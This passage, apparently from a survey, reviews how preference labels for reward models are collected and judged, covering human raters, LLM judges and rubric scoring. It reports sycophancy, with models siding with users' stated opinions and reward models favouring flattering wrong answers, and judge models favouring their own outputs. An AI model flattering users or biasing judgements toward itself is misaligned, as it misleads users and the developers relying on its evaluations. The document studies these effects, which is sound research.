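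NVIDIA measures agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept only the three closest ratings, and to 0.791 after the team dropped the responses that raters still disagreed on. For HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering alone raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

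Keeping the three most similar judgements in that last step is bound to raise agreement, even though no rater became more careful. The pairs that remain are also the easier ones. Bai and colleagues found a related problem when they had workers review each other's conversations. Workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so filtering by agreement would have removed some of the most useful data.

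Careful label collection seems to produce better reward models. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on several datasets and tested the reward models on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8%, compared with 73.9% for the much larger HH-RLHF and 66.1% for the first HelpSteer, which had one rater per response. The prompts and responses also differed between datasets, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to HelpSteer2's extra raters.

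### Ratings compared with choices

A rater can grade each response separately or choose the better of two. Grading scales better because ten responses need ten grades but have 45 possible pairs. Choosing can reveal finer differences, since two responses that both deserve a grade of 3 may not be equally good.

HelpSteer2-Preference compares grades and preferences for the same prompts and responses. Raters first graded each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, then chose between the two responses and stated how strong their preference was. The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness grades. When those grades were equal, raters still favoured one response in 45.5% of cases.

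Wang and colleagues then trained reward models of each type from the same 70-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness grades | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of the choice only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin, as in Llama 2 | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with the loss multiplied by preference strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then the multiplied Bradley-Terry loss | 93.7 |

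The multiplied loss counts a "much better" pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one, so the earlier example's loss of 0.37 would become 1.11. Unlike a margin, it does not require a score gap of a certain size.

The team concludes that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. This is reasonable, but the same people gave both judgements in one sitting, grades first, so the grades may have shaped the choices. Converting existing grades into pairs also differs from asking people to choose, and in the team's early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on converted grades were comparatively poor.

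Preference strength is also hard to compare across groups of raters. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one contractor mostly called a response "better", while those from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters to state stronger preferences, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. A loss weighted by preference strength would treat the gap between the groups as a difference in quality in either case.

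### Length, formatting and confidence

How much raters favor long responses depends partly on how the developer collects the labels. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 in the first HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2, where the correlation between helpfulness and the number of characters was 0.08. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that verbosity influenced raters less, which would make a reward model less likely to learn to favor padding. But HelpSteer2's responses were also three times as long on average, so raters may have had less reason to want more text.

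Instructions can also create a bias. HelpSteer2-Preference told raters to prefer better formatting even when the prompt had not asked for any, and to rank formatting above clarity. A reward model trained on those labels should favour headings and tables. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the team suspects that this is partly why the model hedged on easy questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

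A more common worry is that raters reward confidence. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing, and the other was fluent and detailed but gave the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the wrong answer much higher. The researchers caution that the training data contained only responses written by models, so the answers they wrote themselves may have differed from what the reward models were trained on.

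HelpSteer2's correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.94, but this seems only somewhat reassuring because the same people supplied both. If a false statement convinced them, they would have rated it as both correct and helpful.

### Agreement with the user

The best-known evidence that raters reward sycophancy comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how each feature changed the chance that raters chose a response, with the other features held fixed. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model.

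Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted whether a response was chosen, but no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

In a second experiment, the team showed crowdworkers pairs of responses to 266 common misconceptions. One response explained why the user was wrong, and the other agreed with the user as persuasively as possible. The workers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time. This was a severe test because the team had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic response from 4,096 samples.

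Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge both how far each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They compared HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. Each figure below is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

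| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

When the user's moral claim is invalid, the preference for agreement is much weaker in HH-RLHF but strongest in Arena, which is a concern for developers who train on Arena votes. The three datasets differ in prompts, raters and instructions, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement carries some risk even when the user is right, because a model trained on many such examples may learn that agreement itself earns reward.

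Preference labels may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of their training. After fine-tuning on example answers, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The biggest later increase, in OLMo 3, came mostly from further reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model sided with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after this further stage.

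These results provide less evidence about human raters than the paper's title suggests. The models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o labeled the preference pairs for one of them, Tülu 3. Sharma and colleagues had already noted that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. They criticized Claude 2's reward model for failing to remove it during training, as a good reward model should have.

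### Whose preferences the score averages

Raters sometimes disagree because they have different needs, not because one of them is wrong. A beginner may need the long explanation that an expert finds tedious. If 60% of raters prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the reward model learns to score the short one higher. A policy trained to maximise that score will give everyone the short answer, including the 40% who had good reason to want the long one.

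With three responses, the majority may not have a consistent order. Suppose one rater ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model can only give all three responses the same score, as if nobody had a preference. Lambert connects this kind of problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which showed in 1950 that no voting rule can combine individual rankings and still meet a few basic standards of fairness.

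Developers settle such questions through hiring, instructions and filtering, whether or not they mean to. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, that OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and decided edge cases, and that paying customers supplied most of the prompts. Those customers' interests could differ from their users', for example if a company wanted people to spend as long as possible on its platform.

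Filtering out disagreement also affects the result. NVIDIA dropped pairs with widely differing judgements, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some raters had missed something. Dropping a pair removes noise if a rater overlooked an error, but if raters wanted different things, it removes real disagreement from the training data.

### Separating style from substance

Style control is a statistical method for estimating how much of a preference is due to presentation. Chatbot Arena's operators added it to their rankings in 2024, and the WorldPM study of forum votes uses a related adjustment to compare style effects across annotators. The method builds on a property of the Bradley-Terry model that Liu and colleagues describe: when a score is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to preferences is the same as a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses'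 features. Style can therefore go in as a few extra terms:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + b₁ × length + b₂ × lists + b₃ × headers + b₄ × bold))

Here s is chatbot A's score minus chatbot B's, and each style term is the amount of that feature in A's response minus the amount in B's. The regression estimates the scores and the four weights together from all the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the scores.

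For example, if A beats B in 65% of votes, the total gap is 0.62. If A's responses are longer and the length term accounts for 0.42 of that, the remaining gap is 0.20, and the model predicts that A would win only 55% of votes against responses of equal length. A regression can separate the two effects only if the data include votes in which length varies independently of the chatbot. If one chatbot always wrote long responses and every other always wrote short ones, the votes could not show whether voters liked its length or its content.

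The main objection to adjusting for length is that length can be useful. For example, when a user asks how to fill in a tax form, voters might prefer a response that covers all five steps to one that covers three. The complete response is also longer, so the regression attributes part of its advantage to length, and the adjusted score gives too little credit for completeness. The regression also applies the same weights to every prompt, although a table that helps someone compare phone contracts would be out of place in a letter of condolence. Finally, the method controls only for the features it measures, which don't include a confident tone or flattery.

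Style control relies on correlations, so it provides weaker evidence than an experiment in which researchers rewrite a response to change one feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon.

The method is harder to apply to a reward model than to a ranking. A chatbot in a ranking has one fixed score, but a reward model computes a new score from the text of each response, so the score can itself depend on length. Predictions stay the same if part of the length effect moves from the separate term into the score, so the training loss is the same however the effect is split between them. A developer has to impose the split, for instance by penalising any correlation between score and length.

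NVIDIA instead had raters grade verbosity separately and trained the reward model to predict that grade alongside helpfulness. Wang and colleagues argue that this helps the model distinguish a response's length from its quality. But in the later comparison on RewardBench, a model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, slightly above the 92.4 of a model trained on all five attributes.

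## Comparisons made by GPT-4 and other language models

A language model can compare responses in place of a human rater. Developers give the model a request, two or more responses and an instruction, such as to pick the most helpful response, then store its choice as a label. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. The same responses can get a different label if developers change the model, its version, the prompt or the order of the responses.

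The prompt alone can greatly affect how often a language model's comparisons match those of human raters. When Lee and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2 detailed instructions for comparing summaries, its choices matched the human raters' 77.4% of the time. Adding eight worked examples to the same instructions lowered this to 69.8%.

Developers who use a judge model hosted by its provider have little control over its version. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) warn in *Reliability without Validity* that providers update hosted models, sometimes without announcing it. Providers also withdraw models. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had to use a different judge for a later experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

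### Stored labels, live judges and generative reward models

Most developers use a judge to label a fixed set of pairs, then train a smaller reward model on those labels. Lee and colleagues call this a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The judge runs only during labeling, so even an expensive one may be affordable.

The alternative is to have the judge score each response during training, as the policy generates it. This avoids relying on a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes, but the developer has to pay for a judgement on every response and wait for it. In Lee and colleagues' version, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, then rescaled to between −1 and 1. For example, if the judge puts half its probability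 on 7 and half on 8, the average is 7.5 before rescaling.

The team compared the two approaches on summaries, using the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge in both. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with the live judge 60% of the time, or 56% when adjusted for length. The team suggests that the live judge avoided both staleness and the errors that distillation adds, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

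A generative reward model is a judge that developers have trained further on preference labels. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads two responses and outputs a token naming the better one, with or without writing out its reasoning first. The paper's most successful version writes several analyses of each pair, and training makes those that reached the labelled choice more likely than those that reached the other one.

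In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response named two and the other three. The untrained judge praised the longer list as more comprehensive, while the trained model picked the shorter one because the user had asked for two.

Mahan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of GPT-4 labels, and tested it on held-out pairs. Before training, the model matched 52.3% of the labels when it answered immediately and 67.8% when it reasoned first. After training, the best generative models and a Bradley-Terry model matched about 73% to 74%.

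Across the paper's experiments, generative models did much better than Bradley-Terry models on unfamiliar kinds of task, but only 2% to 6% better than untrained judges. Much of their advantage on new tasks therefore came from the underlying language model. They also required more computation, because each judgment was a majority vote over 32 samples.

### How GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) created UltraFeedback in 2023 to give open-source developers, who could rarely afford human raters, a large and varied set of preference data. They took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B.

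The pool included strong and weak models from the same series. Models in a series often write in a similar style, so no one style always appeared in the better response. The team also added varying instructions, such as to be honest, to make the responses differ more.

GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The average of these four scores determines how the responses to each instruction rank. Each instruction has four responses, which form six possible pairs, for a total of 383,802 pairs across the collection. The published set has 340,025, and the missing 11% are presumably mostly ties.

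Cui and colleagues took four measures against unreliable scoring:

- GPT-4 scored the four aspects separately, because "overall quality" is ambiguous.
- The prompt described what each score from 1 to 5 meant, to keep the standard from shifting.
- All four responses appeared in the same prompt, so that GPT-4 could score them against each other.
- GPT-4 had to write a reason for each score.

These measures mainly reduce random variation. They would not remove a consistent preference in GPT-4's judgments, and the team acknowledges that judges can favour certain positions, lengths and styles.

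The team trained a reward model called UltraRM from Llama 2 13B and measured its pairwise accuracy on four sets of human preferences. One version learned only from GPT-4's labels. Another also learned from human choices in HH-RLHF, OpenAI's summary comparisons and SHP, a collection based on Reddit votes.

| Training data | HH-RLHF helpfulness | OpenAI summaries | SHP | WebGPT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
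| GPT-4 labels only | 66.7% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4 labels and human data | 71.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 65.2% | 71.0% |

Adding human data raised UltraRM's accuracy on the three sets whose training examples it had seen. It made almost no difference on WebGPT, OpenAI's comparisons of answers written using web search, which neither version had trained on. The higher average therefore seems to come from learning the habits of particular groups of raters and voters, and GPT-4's labels alone worked about as well on unfamiliar data.

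The team also had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with each other between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. Guessing would give 33% agreement. GPT-4 agreed more often with the students' majority vote, 68.6% of the time.

GPT-4 and people can agree closely on average but still disagree widely on particular sets of requests. When the team compared its trained policy with other models on three sets, the policy's average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 64.3% according to people. These averages were close partly because differences on individual sets went in opposite directions and partly cancelled. On UltraChat, the win rate was 61.0% according to GPT-4 but 46.3% according to people, while on Evol-Instruct it was 57.1% according to GPT-4 and 68.1% according to people.

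### A direct comparison with human labels

Lee and colleagues tested whether a policy trained on AI labels would be as good as one trained on human labels, which UltraFeedback could not show. They trained policies that differed in the source of their labels. The largest PaLM 2 model was the judge, and a much smaller one was the policy.

For each pair, the judge first wrote out its reasoning. The team then put that reasoning back into the prompt and measured the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. This gives a soft label, which is a probability rather than a choice of one response. The team repeated the process with the responses in the opposite order and averaged the results.

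Suppose the judge prefers response A with probability 0.7 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. Averaging the two gives a label of 0.55, a slight preference for A, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.20 in the Bradley-Terry loss. Using only the first order would give a gap of 0.85, and using only the second would give −0.41, in favour of B. Some teams ask for a plain verdict in each order and count contradictory verdicts as a tie, which would lose the slight preference for A.

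People then judged the trained policies' responses. The starting policy had learned only from example answers.

| Human evaluation | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on PaLM 2 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting policy's | 73% | 71% |
| ... adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting policy's | 64% | 63% |
| ... adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
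| Reply rated harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators directly compared the policy trained on AI labels with the one trained on human labels, neither was significantly better at writing summaries or helpful replies. Much of both policies' apparent gain on summaries came from writing longer ones, but the AI labels worked about as well as the human labels with or without an adjustment for length.

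This is surprising because the AI-labelled reward models were less accurate. On held-out human labels for summaries, the model trained on PaLM 2's labels scored 74.2% and the one trained on human labels scored 79.3%. For helpful replies, the scores were 67.8% and 76.0%. Part of the gap exists because the human-labelled models were tested on the same kind of data they had trained on. Lee and colleagues conclude that pairwise accuracy may not reflect how useful a reward model is in training.

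The result covers three fairly narrow tasks with a small policy, and combining the two kinds of label for summaries did not improve on human labels alone. The result is still the strongest evidence here that AI labels can replace human ones, because people made the final judgements.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured it by showing the judge each pair of summaries in both orders and counting how often it chose the same position both times. The largest PaLM 2 model did so for 18% of pairs, the medium-sized one for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In these cases, the largest model almost always chose the first summary, while the two smaller ones almost always chose the second.

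Averaging over both orders stops either position from having an advantage, but the averaged label gives the reward model no information about which response is better if the judge chose by position alone. For example, if a judge gives the second position a probability of 0.9 whichever response is there, the averaged label is 0.5. With the smallest PaLM 2 model, a developer could pay for two passes on every pair and get little information from half the pairs.

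### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer responses regardless of their quality. Because longer responses are sometimes better, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with human choices from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer response, but agreed much less often when they had chosen the shorter one, because it still tended to pick the longer one.

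The team measures bias as the difference in the judge's accuracy between these two situations. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The human raters also favoured longer responses, so these scores measure how much more strongly the judges favoured them. A reward model trained on the judges' labels would give length more weight than the raters did.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour responses that it wrote itself. Saito and colleagues argue that this matters less for training than for ranking models, because both responses in a training pair usually come from the same policy. UltraFeedback is an exception, because its responses came from a pool of 17 models that included GPT-4, which was also the judge. Four models were drawn at random for each instruction, so GPT-4 should have scored its own response alongside three others for about 24% of instructions.

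Measuring self-preference is difficult because a strong model's own answer may be the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026) avoids this problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each model ranked all eight anonymous answers. If the seven other judges rank Claude's answer fourth on average and Claude ranks it second, Claude's bias on that question is two places.

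All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, including judges whose answers the others considered among the weakest. The bias appeared with and without a list of grading criteria, and telling the judges who had written each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) offers a different explanation for some of these results. A model that gets a hard question wrong may pick its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, and it might pick a similar wrong answer from another model just as often. The paper therefore proposes measuring how often the judge picks wrong answers written by a different model of similar ability, and counting only the excess over that baseline as self-preference.

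Ansari and colleagues' method controls for the quality of the answer but not for mistakes that a judge shares with its own answer. If Claude wrongly classes a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will give too high a rank to an answer that makes the same mistake. Favouritism and shared mistakes do the same harm to a developer who uses the ranking as training data.

### Preference leakage

The bias can extend to models that learned from the judge or a related model, which Li, Sun and colleagues call preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The same three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

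The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% of the time when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and the win rate under GPT-4o is 20% higher than that. The final score is the average of this 20% and the result of the same calculation for Gemini's student.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell to 8.9% when other models from the same series, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged instead, and to 2.8% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which belong to older series.

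The judges could not reliably identify their own students' writing, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82.4% of the time, so the responses did carry traces of their teachers. Rewriting the responses to remove their distinctive style or formatting roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini, which suggests the judges were responding to a familiar manner of writing.

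These students learned from their teachers' text rather than from a judge's labels. Li and colleagues also trained students by direct preference optimisation on pairs labelled by the large models, and the average leakage score was only 5.2%. Training a reward model on stored judge labels is more similar to this second setup, which suggests a smaller problem. But a developer who trains on GPT-4o's labels and then evaluates the result with GPT-4o would still overstate the improvement somewhat. Using an unrelated judge or human evaluators would avoid this.

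### Accuracy depends on the task

A judge can be reliable on one type of task and nearly useless on another. In Tencent's HRLAIF project, Li and colleagues had people check GPT-3.5's labels for each type of task. The first column of figures is for basic labelling, in which GPT-3.5 was given each pair in both orders and reasoned about it.

| Task | Basic labels | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
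| Open questions | 78.1% | Not used |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 56.6% | Not used |

GPT-3.5 did no better than chance at comparing responses to multiple-choice questions. The team therefore gave it the correct answer and asked it to check whether each response reached that answer. Correct responses then automatically beat wrong ones, and GPT-3.5 compared reasoning only when both responses were correct. The team left pairs of wrong responses as ties, which had no effect on training.

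Label quality affected the trained policies. People preferred the policy trained on basic labels to the starting policy more often than not, but the share of its responses that they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the preference to better style and the fall to less accurate answers. With the improved labels, satisfaction rose by 2.08 points, though that policy also had extra safety training. The test had only 240 prompts, so these changes amount to about 11 and 5 responses. The experiment is still a useful warning against relying on a preference test alone, which would have made the first policy look like a success.

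Where there is no answer key, as with a summary or a legal argument, the developer still depends on the judge's own ability.

### Whether better models make better judges

The natural defence of AI labels is that judges improve as models do, as Cui and colleagues argue for UltraFeedback. Lee and colleagues provided early support for this. Their PaLM 2 judges, from smallest to largest, matched human choices on summaries 62.7%, 73.8% and 78.0% of the time.

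GPT-4 is no longer the usual judge. Recent studies use or test GPT-5 and its successors, Claude Opus, Gemini Pro and open-weight models such as Qwen 3.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Developers also use cheaper graders, such as Gemma 4 26B, or their own generative reward models, as NVIDIA does. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. The table shows results for seven of them on MT-Bench, which has human preferences between chatbot responses, and JudgeBench, which has pairs of responses in which one is objectively correct.

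| Judge | Released | Agreement on MT-Bench | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 0.045 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 75.1% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 82.9% | 83.8% | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 0.008 |
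| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.004 |

The defence holds for correctness, since in two years the best judges went from missing a third of the correct responses on JudgeBench to missing about 4%. Their agreement with human preferences hardly changed, but there may be little left to gain, because people agree with each other only about 81% of the time on MT-Bench.

Agreement is much lower in everyday programming. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on choices that developers had made between two pieces of code or two chat replies while working. The best judges predicted these choices only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance, even after the team discarded pairs on which a judge changed its choice when the order was swapped. Other people predicted the developers'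 choices better, but the team checked this on only 30 examples per task.

Whether position bias has shrunk depends on how researchers measure it. Norman and colleagues measure how much a judge's overall rate of choosing the first response differs from 50%. By that measure, most recent judges have little bias, although GPT-5.4 has more than GPT-4o. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical responses and found a bias of at most 0.04.

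Both tests are easy to pass. A judge could reverse its verdict on many pairs when the responses are swapped and still choose the first response half the time, and a judge that sees two identical responses can call a tie. Mittal and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5 failed to give a consistent verdict on about one in four realistic pairs of code edits, so developers still need to present each pair in both orders.

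The evidence on verbosity also conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any judge. They caution that they used only one prompt and switched off the reasoning that some models normally do first. The correlation is oddly low, since even a fair judge should favor longer answers somewhat if longer answers tend to be more complete.

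Soumik padded responses to nearly three times their length without improving them. The share of verdicts for the long version minus the share for the short one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The bias toward longer responses has therefore largely disappeared in some judges but not in others. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that verbosity has a stronger effect than position in judges that assess responses to images and text.

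Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. When the same content was shown as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type, four of the five judges strongly favoured the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. GPT-4o scored +0.10. In a small human comparison, two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

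More capable models do not reliably show less self-preference. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on pairs of responses that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as nearly equal. Some of the models best at telling good responses from bad ones still strongly favoured their own. Asking for a separate comparison on each aspect of quality reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

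Ansari and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from different model families. This should dilute self-preference, because each judge favours a different model's answers. It would do less to reduce formatting bias, because judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all have the same bias and a majority vote would keep it.

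## Scores given against a written rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, such as "gives the correct dose" or "stays under 200 words". Most rubrics give each criterion a weight. A judge, usually a language model, decides which criteria the response meets, and a formula combines those decisions into one score. Anyone who doubts the score can look up the criteria the response failed, information that a preference label alone doesn't provide.

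Developers use rubric scores, like other judgements by language models, either as stored labels for training a reward model or directly as the reward during training. To make stored labels, they either keep each score as a grade or mark the higher-scoring response in each pair as chosen.

A rubric can be general or specific to one prompt. UltraFeedback's rubric is general, because GPT-4 scored every response in the collection on the same four aspects. A rubric for one question about a patient with severe acidosis might instead require the response to recommend about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. A specific rubric gives the judge a definite requirement to check, but each prompt needs its own rubric.

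### From criteria to a score

The usual formula, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Rubrics as Rewards*, adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets and divides by the total weight:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores between 0 and 1, so a longer rubric doesn't by itself produce larger rewards.

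This formula lets minor criteria make up for a major failure. Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child, and the rubric has three criteria: the correct dose (weight 5), how often to repeat it (3) and when to see a doctor (2). Response A gives the correct dose and nothing else. Response B gives a dangerously high dose but meets the other two criteria. Both score 5 out of 10. If the developer is making labels, the tie produces no preference pair. If the score is the reward, training encourages both responses equally. If the rubric also had a criterion of weight 1 for a friendly tone, B could win by 6 to 5.

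If the correct dose carried more weight than all the other criteria combined, a response with the wrong dose could not outscore one with the correct dose. In a rubric with 20 criteria, though, the other 19 would then count for so little that the score would hardly separate responses that all give the correct dose.

Negative weights penalise a fault directly. Suppose the rubric also lists "recommends a dangerous dose" with a weight of −5. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts such penalties and divides by the sum of the positive weights, so A stays at 0.5 and B falls to 0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for avoiding the fault, which makes the scores 0.67 and 0.33. The two formulas always rank responses to the same prompt in the same order. Under both,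 a response that declined to answer would tie with B. For a dangerous response to score below a refusal, the penalty has to be larger than the credit the response can earn elsewhere.

Another solution is to rank mandatory requirements ahead of everything else. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) divides criteria into hard rules and principles. Each hard rule that a response meets adds one point. The judge grades each principle from 0 to 100, and the average grade is divided by 101, so the principles together add less than one point. If the dose is a hard rule and the other two criteria are principles, A scores at least 1 and B at most 0.99. But all hard rules count equally, so a response that meets two trivial ones beats a response that meets only a vital one.

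A developer who is making preference pairs can also set thresholds. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. A chosen response must earn full credit on every essential criterion, except that it may earn partial credit on one. A rejected response must fail at least one essential criterion or earn only partial credit on two. The chosen response must also have a higher total score by a set margin. In the fever example, A qualifies as chosen and B as rejected, but their tied scores fail the margin test, so the pair is discarded, which prevents a wrong label but doesn't produce a right one. In the team's tests on three sets of image questions, training on pairs filtered this way raised average accuracy from 81.1% to 82.7%, while filtering by the final answer alone lowered it to 75.8%.

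Developers can also have the judge read the whole rubric and give the response a single grade from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. A sensible judge would give B a low grade whatever the weights add up to. This method got the best overall results in their experiments, but it loses some of the transparency that makes rubrics attractive, since nobody can see how much each criterion contributed.

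### Where rubrics come from

Experts are the most trusted and most expensive source of rubrics. For HealthBench, clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. Rezaei and colleagues collected human-written rubrics for 1,500 everyday prompts and 1,864 science and mathematics problems, with 49,082 criteria in all. The writers had to make each criterion objective, understandable on its own and limited to one requirement.

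A language model can write rubrics far more cheaply, especially if it sees a good answer first. Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with rubrics from different sources, then tested them on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
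| Rubrics by a language model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

The language model's rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer to draw on. Obtaining those answers also takes work, so using the model saves less than it appears to.

Developers can also extract criteria from existing preference pairs by asking a language model what makes the chosen response better than the rejected one. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CDRRM* that this produces shorter and more useful rubrics than asking for a list of criteria. Most rubrics in the public dataset they examined had at least seven criteria, yet deleting up to three from each training example changed a reward model's accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. They trained their rubric writer on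 only 3,000 examples.

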